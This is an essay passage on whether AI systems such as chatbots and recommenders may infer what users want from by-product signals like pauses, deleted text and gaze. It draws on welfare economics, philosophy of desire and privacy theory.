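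### What can disqualify a choice

Bernheim and Rangel would use other evidence to resolve such conflicts only to show that someone misperceived her options, in which case they would drop that choice. Suppose a man picks x when he hears x and y described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows that his visual processing is impaired, his choice of x is the better guide. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left. We shouldn't infer that they don't care about their safety, because they weren't attending to the traffic.

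The evidence can be much simpler than a brain scan. A person may say she made a mistake because she overlooked or misunderstood information, or a short test may show that she didn't know it. When there is no firm evidence, Bernheim and Rangel suggest provisionally marking a choice as suspect and checking whether the conclusions change without it.

Such evidence can justify ignoring a choice, but it can't be used in place of one. Suppose a recording of a user's gaze shows that she clicked on one draft without ever looking at the other. That is a good reason to ignore the click, but it doesn't suggest that she wanted the other draft. If she looked at both for a long time before clicking, the pause doesn't suggest that she misperceived anything, so her click still counts. Bernheim and Rangel make an exception for people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with severe dementia,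 and would substitute choices made by similar people.

Retractions have a larger role, because people often explain them. Suppose the woman withdraws her request to mention her illness and says she had thought only the personnel department would read the letter. Her original request was based on a misunderstanding, so it doesn't count. If she gives no reason, she has made two conflicting choices a minute apart, and the chatbot has no clear choice to follow when it drafts her next letter.

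Regret isn't enough to disqualify a choice. A user who wishes in the morning that she had read the article may still have understood her options correctly at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options. This protects people from having others overrule choices that merely look unwise. It also means that even if a user sincerely calls last night's clips a waste of time, this criterion gives the app no reason to discount her choice to watch them.

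By-product signals could also count indirectly, as evidence of what a person would choose. Bernheim and Rangel's framework is concerned with what a person would choose in each situation, and they say it makes no difference how an analyst finds that out, so evidence other than choices may play a part. A developer could therefore use pauses to predict what someone would pick from a menu she had never seen, and then defer to the predicted choice. That could let in a great deal of behavioural data, because recommender systems mostly use such data for prediction. It also makes the criterion only as reliable as the predictions.

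### Working out what people want from what they leave alone

Bernheim and Rangel's relation requires knowing what the same person would choose under different conditions, but a new employee usually sees only one default on a pension form. Goldin and Reck developed a method for such cases. It works out what share of a group prefers an option, even if nobody in the group chooses twice. It needs four assumptions, which for a pension plan are:

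- An employee's preference about joining doesn't depend on which option is the default.
- Chance, or something close to it, determines who faces which default.
- Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
- The default pushes people only towards itself, so nobody joins when joining takes effort but leaves when membership is automatic.

Suppose that 90% of employees are in the plan when enrolment is the default, and 50% when it isn't. The 50% who enrol without the help of the default would also have enrolled with it, so half of employees always enrol. The 10% who opt out would also have stayed out if they had needed to opt in, so a tenth never enrol. The remaining 40% follow the default. The consistent choosers are the 50% and the 10%, and the share of them who prefer enrolment is

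50 / (50 + 10) ≈ 83%

The choices of the other 40% don't reveal what they want. The share of all employees who prefer enrolment therefore lies between 50%, if everyone in that group would rather be out of the plan, and 90%, if they would all rather be in it.

Suppose the last assumption is false, and some contrary employees reject whatever the default is. They could be all of the 10% who opt out and 10 of the 50 percentage points who opt in. That would leave only 40% who enrol under either default, so the share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment could be anything from 40% to 100%. But among consistent employees, the share would still be at least 83%. Goldin and Reck show that with enough contrary people, most of a population can prefer one option even though most choose the other under both defaults.

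The same reasoning applies to individuals. If the default pushes everyone the same way, a person who chooses against it has shown what she prefers, but a person who accepts it may just be following the default. A developer who found that users tend to pick whichever draft appears first could therefore learn more from a user who picked the second. Randomising the order would also show what share of consistent users prefer mild drafts, but not whether a particular user who picked the first draft was one of them.

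Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998 its new employees had to opt in to the pension plan, and 49.1% did. Afterwards the firm enrolled them automatically, and 85.9% took part. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred enrolment. The estimate for all employees depends on what one assumes about those who followed the default.

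| Assumptions | Share of all employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|
| The first three only | at least 35.0% |
| All four | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| All four, and consistent employees are at least as likely as the others to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| All four, and consistent and inconsistent employees with the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences | 75.0% |
| All four, and within each such group people follow the default when too little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

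A majority probably wanted to be in the plan, since both point estimates are well above half. But the choices and the four assumptions alone don't establish this, because they also allow for a share just below half. The data give some support to the assumption in the third row, because in groups where more employees chose consistently, more of those consistent employees preferred enrolment.

Researchers can also learn about the people who follow the default by making it easier to choose. In a made-up version of the data-sharing example, Goldin and Reck suppose that a change such as less time pressure raises the share of consistent customers from 75% to 95%, and the share who opt in from 40% to 45%. So of the 20% of customers who became consistent, only a quarter wanted to share their data, compared with 53% of those who had been consistent all along. A company that assumed its inattentive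 customers wanted the same as its attentive ones would greatly overestimate how many of them wanted to share their data.

The assumption that consistent people choose what they prefer is the most doubtful of the four. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that it fails if a bias leads people to make the same mistake under every default. An employee who always stays out of the plan because she puts too much weight on money now would count as not wanting a pension. A user who clicks on misleading headlines wherever they appear on the page is also consistent, and so would count as preferring them.

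### Modelling the distortion

Other economists use inconsistent choices as evidence. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has a single ranking that reflects her welfare, and that some mental process distorts it in ways that vary with the circumstances. They describe this process with a distortion function, which lists all the rankings her behaviour could display for each underlying ranking she might have. An analyst then keeps only the underlying rankings that could have produced all her observed behaviour.

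One such process is satisficing, an idea of Herbert Simon's. A satisficer looks through the options in order and takes the first that is good enough. If none is, she goes back and takes the best. Her standard may differ from one day to the next. In Rubinstein and Salant's example, someone sees options in alphabetical order and chooses c over a on Mondays but a over c on Fridays. If he is a satisficer, he prefers c, because on Mondays he passed over a to get to it. On Fridays he may have taken a only because it came first and was good enough.

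The same reasoning gives a ranking for the article and the clip, if their value to the user doesn't depend on the hour. Suppose the app always lists the clip first. At noon she passes over it and takes the article, so the article must be better. At midnight her standard is lower, and she takes the clip because she sees it first. But if the app lists the article first, the same two clicks imply that she prefers the clip. And if the app doesn't let her scroll back to an item she passed, the clicks don't imply a ranking when the clip is listed first, because at noon she may have rejected both and been left with the last item.

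Even when someone always ranks one option above a second, a model of distortion can imply that she prefers the second. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who ranks four options twice, first as c, b, a, d and then as d, b, a, c. Bernheim and Rangel's relation would rank b above a, because both answers do. But if we assume that anyone who reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking also reverses everything between them, only two true rankings could have produced both answers: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both rank a above b. If the first is right, she swapped a and b in her first answer and reversed the whole list in her second, and both changes put a below b.

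Whether to accept such a conclusion depends on whether the model can be checked. Rubinstein and Salant call their assumptions "testable" (the quotation marks are theirs), and to some extent they are. The Monday choices rule out a satisficer who can't go back to earlier options. Such a person would choose c from all three options only if neither a nor b was good enough, so from a and b alone he would end up with b, the last one he saw. The actual choice from a and b was a.

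Bernheim objects that ruling out some models still leaves too many. Any pattern of behaviour has many possible explanations once an economist allows for distortions, and the assumptions needed to choose among them are hard to justify and may be impossible to verify. Goldin and Reck agree that conclusions about welfare often depend on a choice between models that economists can hardly tell apart by observing behaviour. Their own assumptions hold under a wide range of models, which is a large part of their method's appeal. A deeper doubt is whether a single true ranking exists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists for imagining a rational agent inside each inconsistent person.

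Bernheim's argument is more convincing, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about anti-rational planners is the extreme case. A distortion model is still useful where there is independent evidence for it, for example if eye-tracking showed that a user stopped at the first acceptable item. This by-product signal would support the model of how she chooses, and it would support a conclusion about what she wants only through that model.

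### When people mind having to choose

So far, everyone has assumed that an option is worth the same to a person whether she picks it or somebody picks it for her. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) tested that assumption in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. They borrow an example from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which a woman called Norma has to divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel guilty if she didn't, but she would love someone else to decide and give her all the money. She can't reveal this by handing the decision to a person who would do so, because she would feel just as responsible for that.

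Let U(X, x) be how well off Norma is when she chooses x from the set of options X. Adding any amount W(X) that depends only on the set changes the value of every option in the set equally, so she makes the same choice as before. Her choices therefore give no evidence of how she feels about facing one set instead of another. Reward models for chatbots have the same limitation, because anything the user feels about having to choose between two answers cancels out of the comparison.

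In the online experiment, participants chose how to divide small sums with a partner. For example, they could take $2 and leave the partner $0.50, or take $4 and leave the partner nothing. On other screens, a computer picked the division. Participants reported how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each outcome gave them or would give them. The researchers estimated from the choices how much weight participants put on these feelings, then used the weights to compare divisions that participants had chosen with the same divisions picked by the computer.

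Participants were better off with any given division when the computer picked it without revealing the alternative. The difference was larger for unequal divisions, presumably because participants no longer felt guilty about them. Their own choices therefore exaggerated how much they wanted equal divisions. In some cases, a person who chose the more equal division would have preferred to be given the less equal one. Just knowing that a more profitable alternative existed also made participants worse off.

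The researchers also offered participants between $3 and $5 to avoid the decision, without their partner finding out that there had been one. Economists often use such payments to measure how much people dislike facing a decision. But dividing the money and avoiding the decision each became less attractive when the other was available, so the payments did not measure this accurately.

The stakes were a few dollars, and the estimates rely on people's reports of their own feelings and on the premise that people ultimately care only about their states of mind. But the effect is probably not confined to small sums, because people in separate surveys said that unpleasant emotions led them to avoid important decisions about money, health and careers. It also matters for assistants that act for people. The woman may pick the mild draft because she would feel guilty about choosing the blunt one,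 even though she might be pleased if the chatbot had written only a blunt one. Asking her to compare the two drafts repeatedly would not reveal this.

Bernheim and Rangel would not let any other evidence replace choice. In work with Kim and Taubinsky, Bernheim has partly moved away from that position. Choices still determine how much each feeling counts, but researchers can now conclude from reports of feelings that someone would be better off with an option she never picks. But the reports in the experiment were deliberate answers to questions, not pauses that the researchers had to interpret.

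### Whether choices can speak for themselves

Kolmar (2026) argues in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* that revealed preference cannot let economists assess people's welfare without deciding what people ought to value, although it is attractive because it seems to do so. Before economists can derive any ranking from behaviour, they have to answer questions that behaviour leaves open, including what counts as a separate option, what people's preferences are about, what rule they choose by, and how satisfying a preference relates to what they experience. New options add a further difficulty because people have no experience of them.

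Most of these questions have already come up. Asking whether a clip at midnight is the same option as a clip at noon is asking what counts as a separate option. Norma's case depends on whether her preferences are about the money alone or also about having to choose. Assuming a rule of choice, satisficing, turned two conflicting clicks into a definite preference. Kolmar concludes that anyone who answers such questions relies on a view about what is good for people regardless of their own attitudes. He argues that the theory, though presented as deferring to the individual, is in practice an objective theory of well-being whose commitments nobody has defended.

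In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) reach the milder conclusion that economists have to state openly which values they rely on. This seems right, and Bernheim and Rangel could accept much of it. They admit that analysts will differ on where to draw the line between options and ancillary conditions, and they see showing where those disagreements lie as a merit of their framework.

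Kolmar's stronger claim is less convincing. An app developer who treats the hour as irrelevant assumes something about what matters to the user, but not necessarily about what ought to matter to her. She could correct that assumption, for example by saying that clips are better for her when she is tired. If the developer defers to her, her own attitudes still determine what is good for her. But the developer then has to ask her, which Samuelson's approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

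## The view that what people endorse on reflection decides

On another view, a signal counts if the person would approve, on reflection, of others acting on it, even if she never voiced or chose it. The line the woman deleted should shape her letter if she would agree, after thinking it over, that the accusation belongs there. If she would be glad she had deleted it, the chatbot should leave it out, however strongly she felt when she typed it.

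This view appeals mostly because it gives the person herself the last word. But she has usually not done the reflecting, so somebody has to guess how it would turn out or ask her to do it.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest wants an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

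The guest violates Samuelson's axiom because she chooses nothing over the apple when it is the only one, but chooses the apple over nothing when there is a second. The unambiguous choice relation ranks neither option above the other, even though she isn't confused about anything.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to make sense of a guest who takes an apple from a basket of two but not from a basket of one. They write a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a set of options and an option the person may not take from that set. For the guest, the only forbidden pair is the basket with one apple and that apple. A ranking explains her choices if it places whatever she picks at least as high as everything the norm allowed her to pick. With one apple in the basket, the norm allowed her only to take nothing, so her choice doesn't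 show how much she wanted the apple. With two, she was free to take one and did, so she prefers an apple to nothing.

But the observer has to know the norm already. Bossert and Suzumura accept any list of prohibitions that leaves at least one permitted option in every set, including a list that forbids everything the guest didn't pick, which would fit any behaviour.

So she does want the apple, though her choice conceals it. A glance at the basket might reveal it. But she knew she wanted the apple when she decided to leave it for someone else, so a host who noticed the glance and put the apple on her plate would be overriding her decision. On the endorsement view, the glance is good evidence that she wants the apple but a poor reason to serve it to her, unless she would approve of that. Some guests would. Like Norma, who hoped that somebody else would give her all the money, they would enjoy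 the apple if getting it weren't their doing. Others would be embarrassed, and the host couldn't tell the two kinds of guest apart by their glances.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the best-known vocabulary for this view in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to move her to act. A person can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, but does not want to take it. An unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug, his behaviour shows which desire was stronger, but not which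 one he identifies with.

The woman's lingering over the blunt draft may show a first-order desire to be blunt, but it doesn't show whether she wants to act on that desire. The deleted line seems more informative, because she may have typed it in anger and deleted it when she decided not to act on that anger. If so, the chatbot should respect the deletion. But she may have deleted the line out of a timidity she is ashamed of, in which case the timidity is what she would rather not act on.

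Another philosopher, Gary Watson, objected that second-order desires are only more desires, and it's unclear why they should have special authority. Bernheim and Rangel had a similar doubt about choices between choices. The woman might disapprove of her own anger only because her manager has spent years telling her she is difficult.

The economist John Harsanyi instead distinguished between manifest and true preferences. A person's manifest preferences are the ones behind their actual behaviour, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Frankfurt's distinction concerns attitudes people actually have, whereas they may never form true preferences in Harsanyi's sense.

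For Harsanyi, a pause is at most evidence of a manifest preference, which someone must still correct for error. If the woman typed the deleted line in a rage, her true preference may be to leave it out, but if she deleted it because she wrongly believed that her manager could read the chat, her true preference may be to keep it. Harsanyi also excluded malice, envy and similar preferences from the social good, so a wish to humiliate the manager would not count towards it even if she still had that wish after careful thought.

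### What designers have tried

Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, recall a warning from the 1960s about software Warren Teitelman built to correct programmers' errors by working out what they had meant to type. Critics complained that its corrections matched what Teitelman would have meant rather than what the programmer using it meant.

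Most of their paper is an invented meeting at a technology company whose product suggests what its three billion users should do next. The executives must agree on what the product should maximise. One proposes engagement, corrected by occasionally asking users how far they are doing what they most want to do. A second would minimise regret by having users rate how well each of their past activities matched what their ideal self would do. The company's ethicist would rely on the engagement and regret of similar users with more experience of life, or on a philosophy or religion that each user picks.

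The first two proposals both ask for the user's approval, but at different times. Someone watching clips at midnight might say she is doing exactly what she wants, then regret it in the morning. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have modelled such conflicts mathematically. Regret is also an imperfect measure. The ethicist objects that someone who regrets what she did can't know whether she would have regretted the alternative more, and another executive finds it disrespectful to override present desires for an inferred ideal. Lyngs and colleagues find few decisive arguments for any one measure, though they think simply counting clicks is clearly worse than the alternatives. They suggest letting users choose how a system infers their preferences.

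In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply something like Frankfurt's distinction to recommendations. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad she enjoys it has what Ashton and Franklin call a righteous one. Both may watch to the end, so viewing records won't distinguish them.

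Meta-preferences also affect whether a system may change what people like. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that served only current tastes would never help with that. Other researchers have proposed penalising recommenders for shifting users' preferences away from how they would develop under random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin object that this ignores whether the user welcomes the shift. Their paper is a short proposal without an experiment, so it doesn't show how well a system could learn meta-preferences in practice.

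*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether AI should be aligned with preferences at all. It models people as judging the options by separate standards, weighing those standards against each other where they can, and then choosing. The woman might judge the blunt draft more honest and the mild one safer, and give safety more weight because she needs a reference. A chatbot that had learned only that she prefers mild letters would then write too mildly to a close friend, with whom she can safely be honest.

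The same paper recommends models that explain people's errors by their limited time and attention, and that give more weight to decisions made after longer deliberation. Under such a model, the woman's long look at the blunt draft would strengthen the evidence for the mild one, because she considered the alternative and still rejected it. A system that treated lingering as attraction would instead count that look as evidence for the blunt draft.

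*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that aiming at the preferences people would have after reflection is only a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people also change through drift, deliberate effort, transformative experiences, or adaptation to oppressive surroundings, and their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones. The paper proposes that an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It should not assume that it knows what a person wants, pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better, or ignore other people's values. It should also recognise that the person's values can take priority over an immediate request. This is sensible, but a good assistant still has to find out what the person values, and somebody has to decide when those values outweigh the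 request.

### Whether reflection has a stable answer

Reflection doesn't always remove the influence of the moment, though it is supposed to. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. The snack was a week away, so they had no immediate temptation to resist, but their hunger still seems to have affected their choice.

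Answers to direct questions can be just as unstable. In a 1990 experiment, students put a median value of $7.12 on a coffee mug when they had to say what they would sell it for, but $3.12 when they had to choose between getting the mug and getting money. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake.

People may also describe a flattering version of themselves when asked what they want. A user who says she wants more poetry and fewer cat videos may be describing the person she would like to be. Others answer honestly but are wrong about what they want. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that people often misjudge their own mental states, especially their emotions.

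Fanciullo also distinguishes genuine preferences, which are for things that attract us, from behavioural preferences, which are for things we are merely disposed to do, such as going to the dentist. He ties welfare to genuine preferences. The dinner guest genuinely prefers the apple, so on this account eating it might make her better off, even though on reflection she would leave it. What people endorse can therefore differ from what is good for them. Genuine desires also direct attention, so someone who wants wine notices the glass and the corkscrew. This gives some support to using gaze as evidence of what would be good for a person, although Fanciullo currently knows of no reliable way to measure genuine preferences.

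The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein want to steer people towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard is close to Harsanyi's idea of true preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden make the deeper objection that it gives a definite answer only if a person's choices under those conditions wouldn't depend on how somebody presented the options.

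*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* tests this assumption with Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed. The paper compares him with SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like Joe. There is no obvious reason to think SuperReasoner would be unaffected by the cake's position, because Joe has made no error of logic or fact that better reasoning would correct. He notices the cake more, and then wants it. Infante and colleagues conclude that economists have imagined a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person, without any psychological account of how that agent forms its preferences.

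They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Addressing the letter to the wrong person would be a similar mistake. But there is no independent standard for ranking the mild draft against the blunt one.

Other researchers have tried to defend the approach. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent, if they understand rationality as a matter of structure rather than of how people reason. Sugden has continued to argue for the original criticism.

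### Informed judgements without true preferences

In later work, Bernheim accepts much of this criticism. He calls true preferences fictions, and thinks people probably combine the many good and bad aspects of their experience into an overall judgement only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. The weights they use may depend on the context. But he still sees a reason to defer to those judgements, since a person's life is her own and only she knows how it feels.

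As in his work with Rangel, he makes an exception for judgements that rest on a misunderstanding. He imagines Norma choosing between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas more than apples, and apples more than pears. She picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her choice of box is a mistake, though there is nothing wrong with her taste in fruit. Where properly informed judgements conflict, he still accepts an incomplete ranking.

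The boxes also illustrate the philosopher Daniel Hausman's point against revealed preference, that choices are evidence of preferences only in combination with beliefs. An observer who knew what was in the boxes, but not what Norma thought was in them, would wrongly infer that she prefers pears to apples. Similarly, if the woman deleted her accusation because she thought the chatbot would refuse to write it, the deletion is no evidence that she wants it left out, and a recording of her keystrokes doesn't include what she believed.

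Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of the options after considering everything she thinks relevant. Fanciullo reports Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. She would have preferred wine if she hadn't promised, but all things considered she prefers water. Hausman doesn't think that satisfying such preferences constitutes welfare, but he thinks choices can be evidence of welfare if people know their options, exercise good judgement, and choose out of self-interest. Jill and the dinner guest both fail the last condition. Infante and colleagues criticised Hausman because he favours correcting for flaws such as inertia and inattention, but in *On the Econ within* (2016) they acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

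The objection about the inner agent is convincing against a system that claims to compute what someone would want if she were perfectly rational. It is weaker against the view that her actual, informed judgement should decide, because that judgement need not exist before she makes it. But on this view she has to make the judgement herself, and a system can't make it for her by analysing her pauses.

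### Showing people the inference

On this view, designers should show people what the system has inferred and let them confirm, correct or refuse it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could show a user its inference that she likes 1970s musicals, along with the films it was based on. If she disagrees, the system can treat those viewings as an anomaly, since she may have watched the films to keep her father company.

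A chatbot could likewise ask the woman whether she wants a more direct letter. She might say yes, or that she would love to be direct, but not in this letter, or that it should stop guessing from how long she looks at things. In the second case she confirms the desire but doesn't want the chatbot to act on it, and in the third she withdraws permission to guess without saying whether the guess was right.

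*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* discusses a medical proposal that uses questions in a similar way. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict each other. The economists behind the proposal would correct the answers statistically, but only because the patient can't reconsider them in an interview. A chatbot user can answer questions, so there is less excuse for correcting her preferences without asking. An interview may lead a patient to form a consistent preference rather than uncover one she already had, but that seems acceptable as long as the questions don't push her towards a particular answer.

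Asking takes up people's attention. Suppose the chatbot is 73% confident that the woman wants the mild draft, and a wrong guess would waste a minute of her time. If her answer is reliable, asking saves her 0.27 × 60, or about 16 seconds, on average. The question is worth her time only if she can read and answer it faster than that. At 95% confidence, asking saves 3 seconds, which is probably too little. A sensible designer would therefore have the system ask only when it is unsure or a mistake would be serious, and it would act on its other inferences without anyone's approval. Letting users choose general settings in advance, as Lyngs and colleagues suggest, takes less effort, but someone who approves of a setting may not approve of every inference the system makes under it.

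Many people will ignore the question, just as most never press the thumbs-up button, so the designer has to choose a default. If the system keeps an inference unless the user objects, it will treat inattention as approval. If it discards the inference unless she agrees, it will lose many inferences she would have endorsed. The second default fits the view better, because the view requires her approval, and she hasn't given it if she ignored the question.

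Confirmation doesn't prevent manipulation either. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change users' meta-preferences and then legitimately change their preferences. If developers reward a system for how often people confirm its inferences, the system might also learn to tell people flattering things about themselves.

Finally, asking people what they endorse can change their answer. Bossert and Suzumura recount another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes the visitor's opinion of the host. If the chatbot offers to mention the bullying, the woman learns that it read a line she had deleted. She may refuse a sentence she would otherwise have approved, and she may stop drafting in the chat window. Refusing also can't undo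 the reading, because the chatbot had to read the line before it could ask.

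## The view that what people hold back should not be used

The views described so far disagree about which behaviour is evidence of what people want. On another view, which concerns permission, a developer can wrong someone by correctly inferring what she chose not to disclose. Suppose the woman would have liked her letter better with the line about her manager in it. A chatbot that worked this out from the deleted line would write a better letter, but the developer would have overridden her decision to keep the opinion to herself.

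Everyone draws conclusions about other people all the time, so defenders of this view have to explain which inferences are wrong and why.

### What an action normally reveals

The philosopher Andrei Marmor argues in *What Is the Right to Privacy?*, which *Marmor on Privacy* (2014) quotes at length, that the right to privacy protects people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. They can have that control only if they can roughly predict what their actions will reveal, and to whom.

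In his typical case, you have good reason to assume that doing X reveals Y to A, and you decide whether to do X on that basis. Then somebody secretly arranges things so that doing X also reveals Y to other people or something else to A. You still choose whether to do X, but you no longer control what you disclose by doing it.

The woman has good reason to assume that typing in a text box reveals nothing until she presses send. If the developer secretly records what she types, she discloses the line by typing it and can't take it back by deleting it. She also expects a message to reveal its words, but not that it took her four minutes and three attempts to write.

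Some text boxes already send what people type before they submit it, and people know this. A search engine suggests queries as people type, so they can see that it is receiving their text. A chatbot that visibly reacted to half-written sentences would give them the same warning.

Marmor doesn't think a warning is always enough. He imagines a government that announces it will record every phone call. Nobody would be deceived, and people could still talk privately with a friend in Chicago by flying there. But the policy would leave them too little control over an important part of their lives. A woman who learns that one chatbot records unsent text can write her draft in another program and paste it in. That burden is small, so a clear warning is probably enough, though it would not be if every program people write in recorded unsent text.

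Marmor accepts that it is vague how much control is reasonable. He thinks people also disagree about privacy because many of them are really worried about misuse of their information. We mind who has our credit card number only because someone might misuse it. Similarly, the woman may care little whether a company stores her deleted line but care a great deal whether her manager sees it. A reliable promise never to share the line would remove her worry about her manager, but it would not restore her control over what she disclosed to the company.

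Véliz (2022), in *Self-Presentation and Privacy Online*, objects that privacy is different from control over self-presentation. Suppose spies bug your home because they suspect the cousin who lives with you. They never interfere with how you present yourself, but you have clearly lost privacy. Véliz thinks Marmor would have to deny this. Marmor could reply that the spies are an audience you didn't know you had, so by his test you have lost privacy too. For Véliz, people have privacy to the extent that others have not accessed their personal information. So the woman loses privacy if an engineer reads her deleted line, even if this never affects her letter. It is less clear whether she loses any if the line sits in a database that nobody opens.

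In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) objects that Marmor's account also counts too many acts as invasions of privacy. Suppose you email friends abroad to tell them you have fallen in love, and your housemate secretly scrambles the message so that they can't read it. Your housemate has reduced your control over how you present yourself, but nobody has learned anything about you. A chatbot that refused to write the woman's accusation would likewise limit what she could say, but it wouldn't invade her privacy.

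On Menges's own account, others should not pass on personal information about someone unless doing so expresses her "deep self", meaning her stable intrinsic desires, and does not conflict with it. Menges considered using Frankfurt's second-order desires (desires about one's own desires) instead, but small children may not have any. For example, a three-year-old with chickenpox has never thought about whether she wants her grandfather to know, but her father doesn't infringe her privacy by telling him, because she loves having her grandfather nurse her. A company that records every line its users delete does so regardless of what they care about, so on this account it would usually infringe their privacy.

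### Why people conceal things

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (2002) argues in *Concealment and Exposure* that being exposed is damaging even when nobody disapproves, so the woman would be harmed even if nobody thought worse of her. He thinks civilization depends on conventions of reticence, which separate people's unruly inner lives from the limited space they share and let people with conflicting values live together peacefully. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, Nagel also distinguishes such restraint from dishonesty, because everyone knows the conventions. The woman's manager knows that resignation letters leave things out, so a polite one doesn't deceive him.

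Another philosopher, David Velleman, connects concealment with self-control in his reading of Genesis, which The Wilson Quarterly's *Shame on Us* summarises. Adam and Eve gained private selves when they became able to choose against their inclinations. Their nakedness then shamed them because their bodies might respond to instinct against their will. Velleman thinks everyone needs a public persona to deal with other people, and that this persona necessarily differs from the private self. The woman chose against an inclination when she deleted her line, and a chatbot that put the accusation back would be favouring that inclination over her choice. Her lingering over the blunt draft is more like the nakedness, since it may reveal an inclination she never decided to show.

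As Véliz recounts, Goffman compared social life to a theatre with a front stage and a backstage. Waiters perform in the dining room and relax in the kitchen. He also described how people help each other keep up their personas, as when customers look away from a waiter's small mistake. The text box is like the kitchen until a user presses send.

These arguments mostly concern what people know about each other. A chatbot is a different kind of audience, and some people may tell it things precisely because no person is listening. But a 1983 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gives a reason for concern even if no human ever reads the drafts. The court held, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, that people who can't tell who knows what about them may be much less free to make their own plans and decisions. A woman who isn't sure whether anyone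 can see her drafts may stop writing down thoughts she hasn't made up her mind about.

### Inferring distress from public tweets

Rumbold and Wilson (2018) argue in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* that people who publish information about themselves can still have a right to privacy over what others infer from it.

Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar in 2014. A Twitter user could sign up, and Radar would scan the public tweets of everyone she followed and alert her if someone seemed to be having a tough time. It didn't tell the people she followed or ask for their consent. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Within a couple of days a petition accused it of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and nine days after the launch it took the app offline for good.

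The charity's reasoning resembles that of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She held that someone who leaves a private picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it has waived her right to keep it private, even if she left it there by accident. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident, just as a person who forgets her keys in the car hasn't given the car away. They argue that even if your neighbours argue so loudly that you can't help hearing them, you should avoid listening closely or repeating what they said.

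Rumbold and Wilson apply the same reasoning to inferences. In their example, an actress, Annabel, puts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs. She has a rare disorder that she has kept secret, and she doesn't know that experts can detect it from her DNA. A researcher who works this out and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy. They accept that Sherlock Holmes would at least infringe that right merely by deducing the disorder from stories she told him at a party.

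Rumbold and Wilson limit this view considerably. People have to refrain from drawing a conclusion only if they have reason to think that the information was private and that the person would want to keep it so. Nobody has to avoid a conclusion that they can't help drawing. If a friend says he spent the summer training as a chef, you may be unable to avoid realizing that he didn't when you taste his coq au vin. Infringing someone's privacy is also sometimes justified. If you work out that your sister has lost her job, you may be right to tell the family so that they can support her. Rumbold and Wilson would let researchers look for signs of flu in tweets, since flu carries no stigma and the users are already tweeting about their symptoms, but they would not let Radar look for suicidal thoughts, which most people treat as private.

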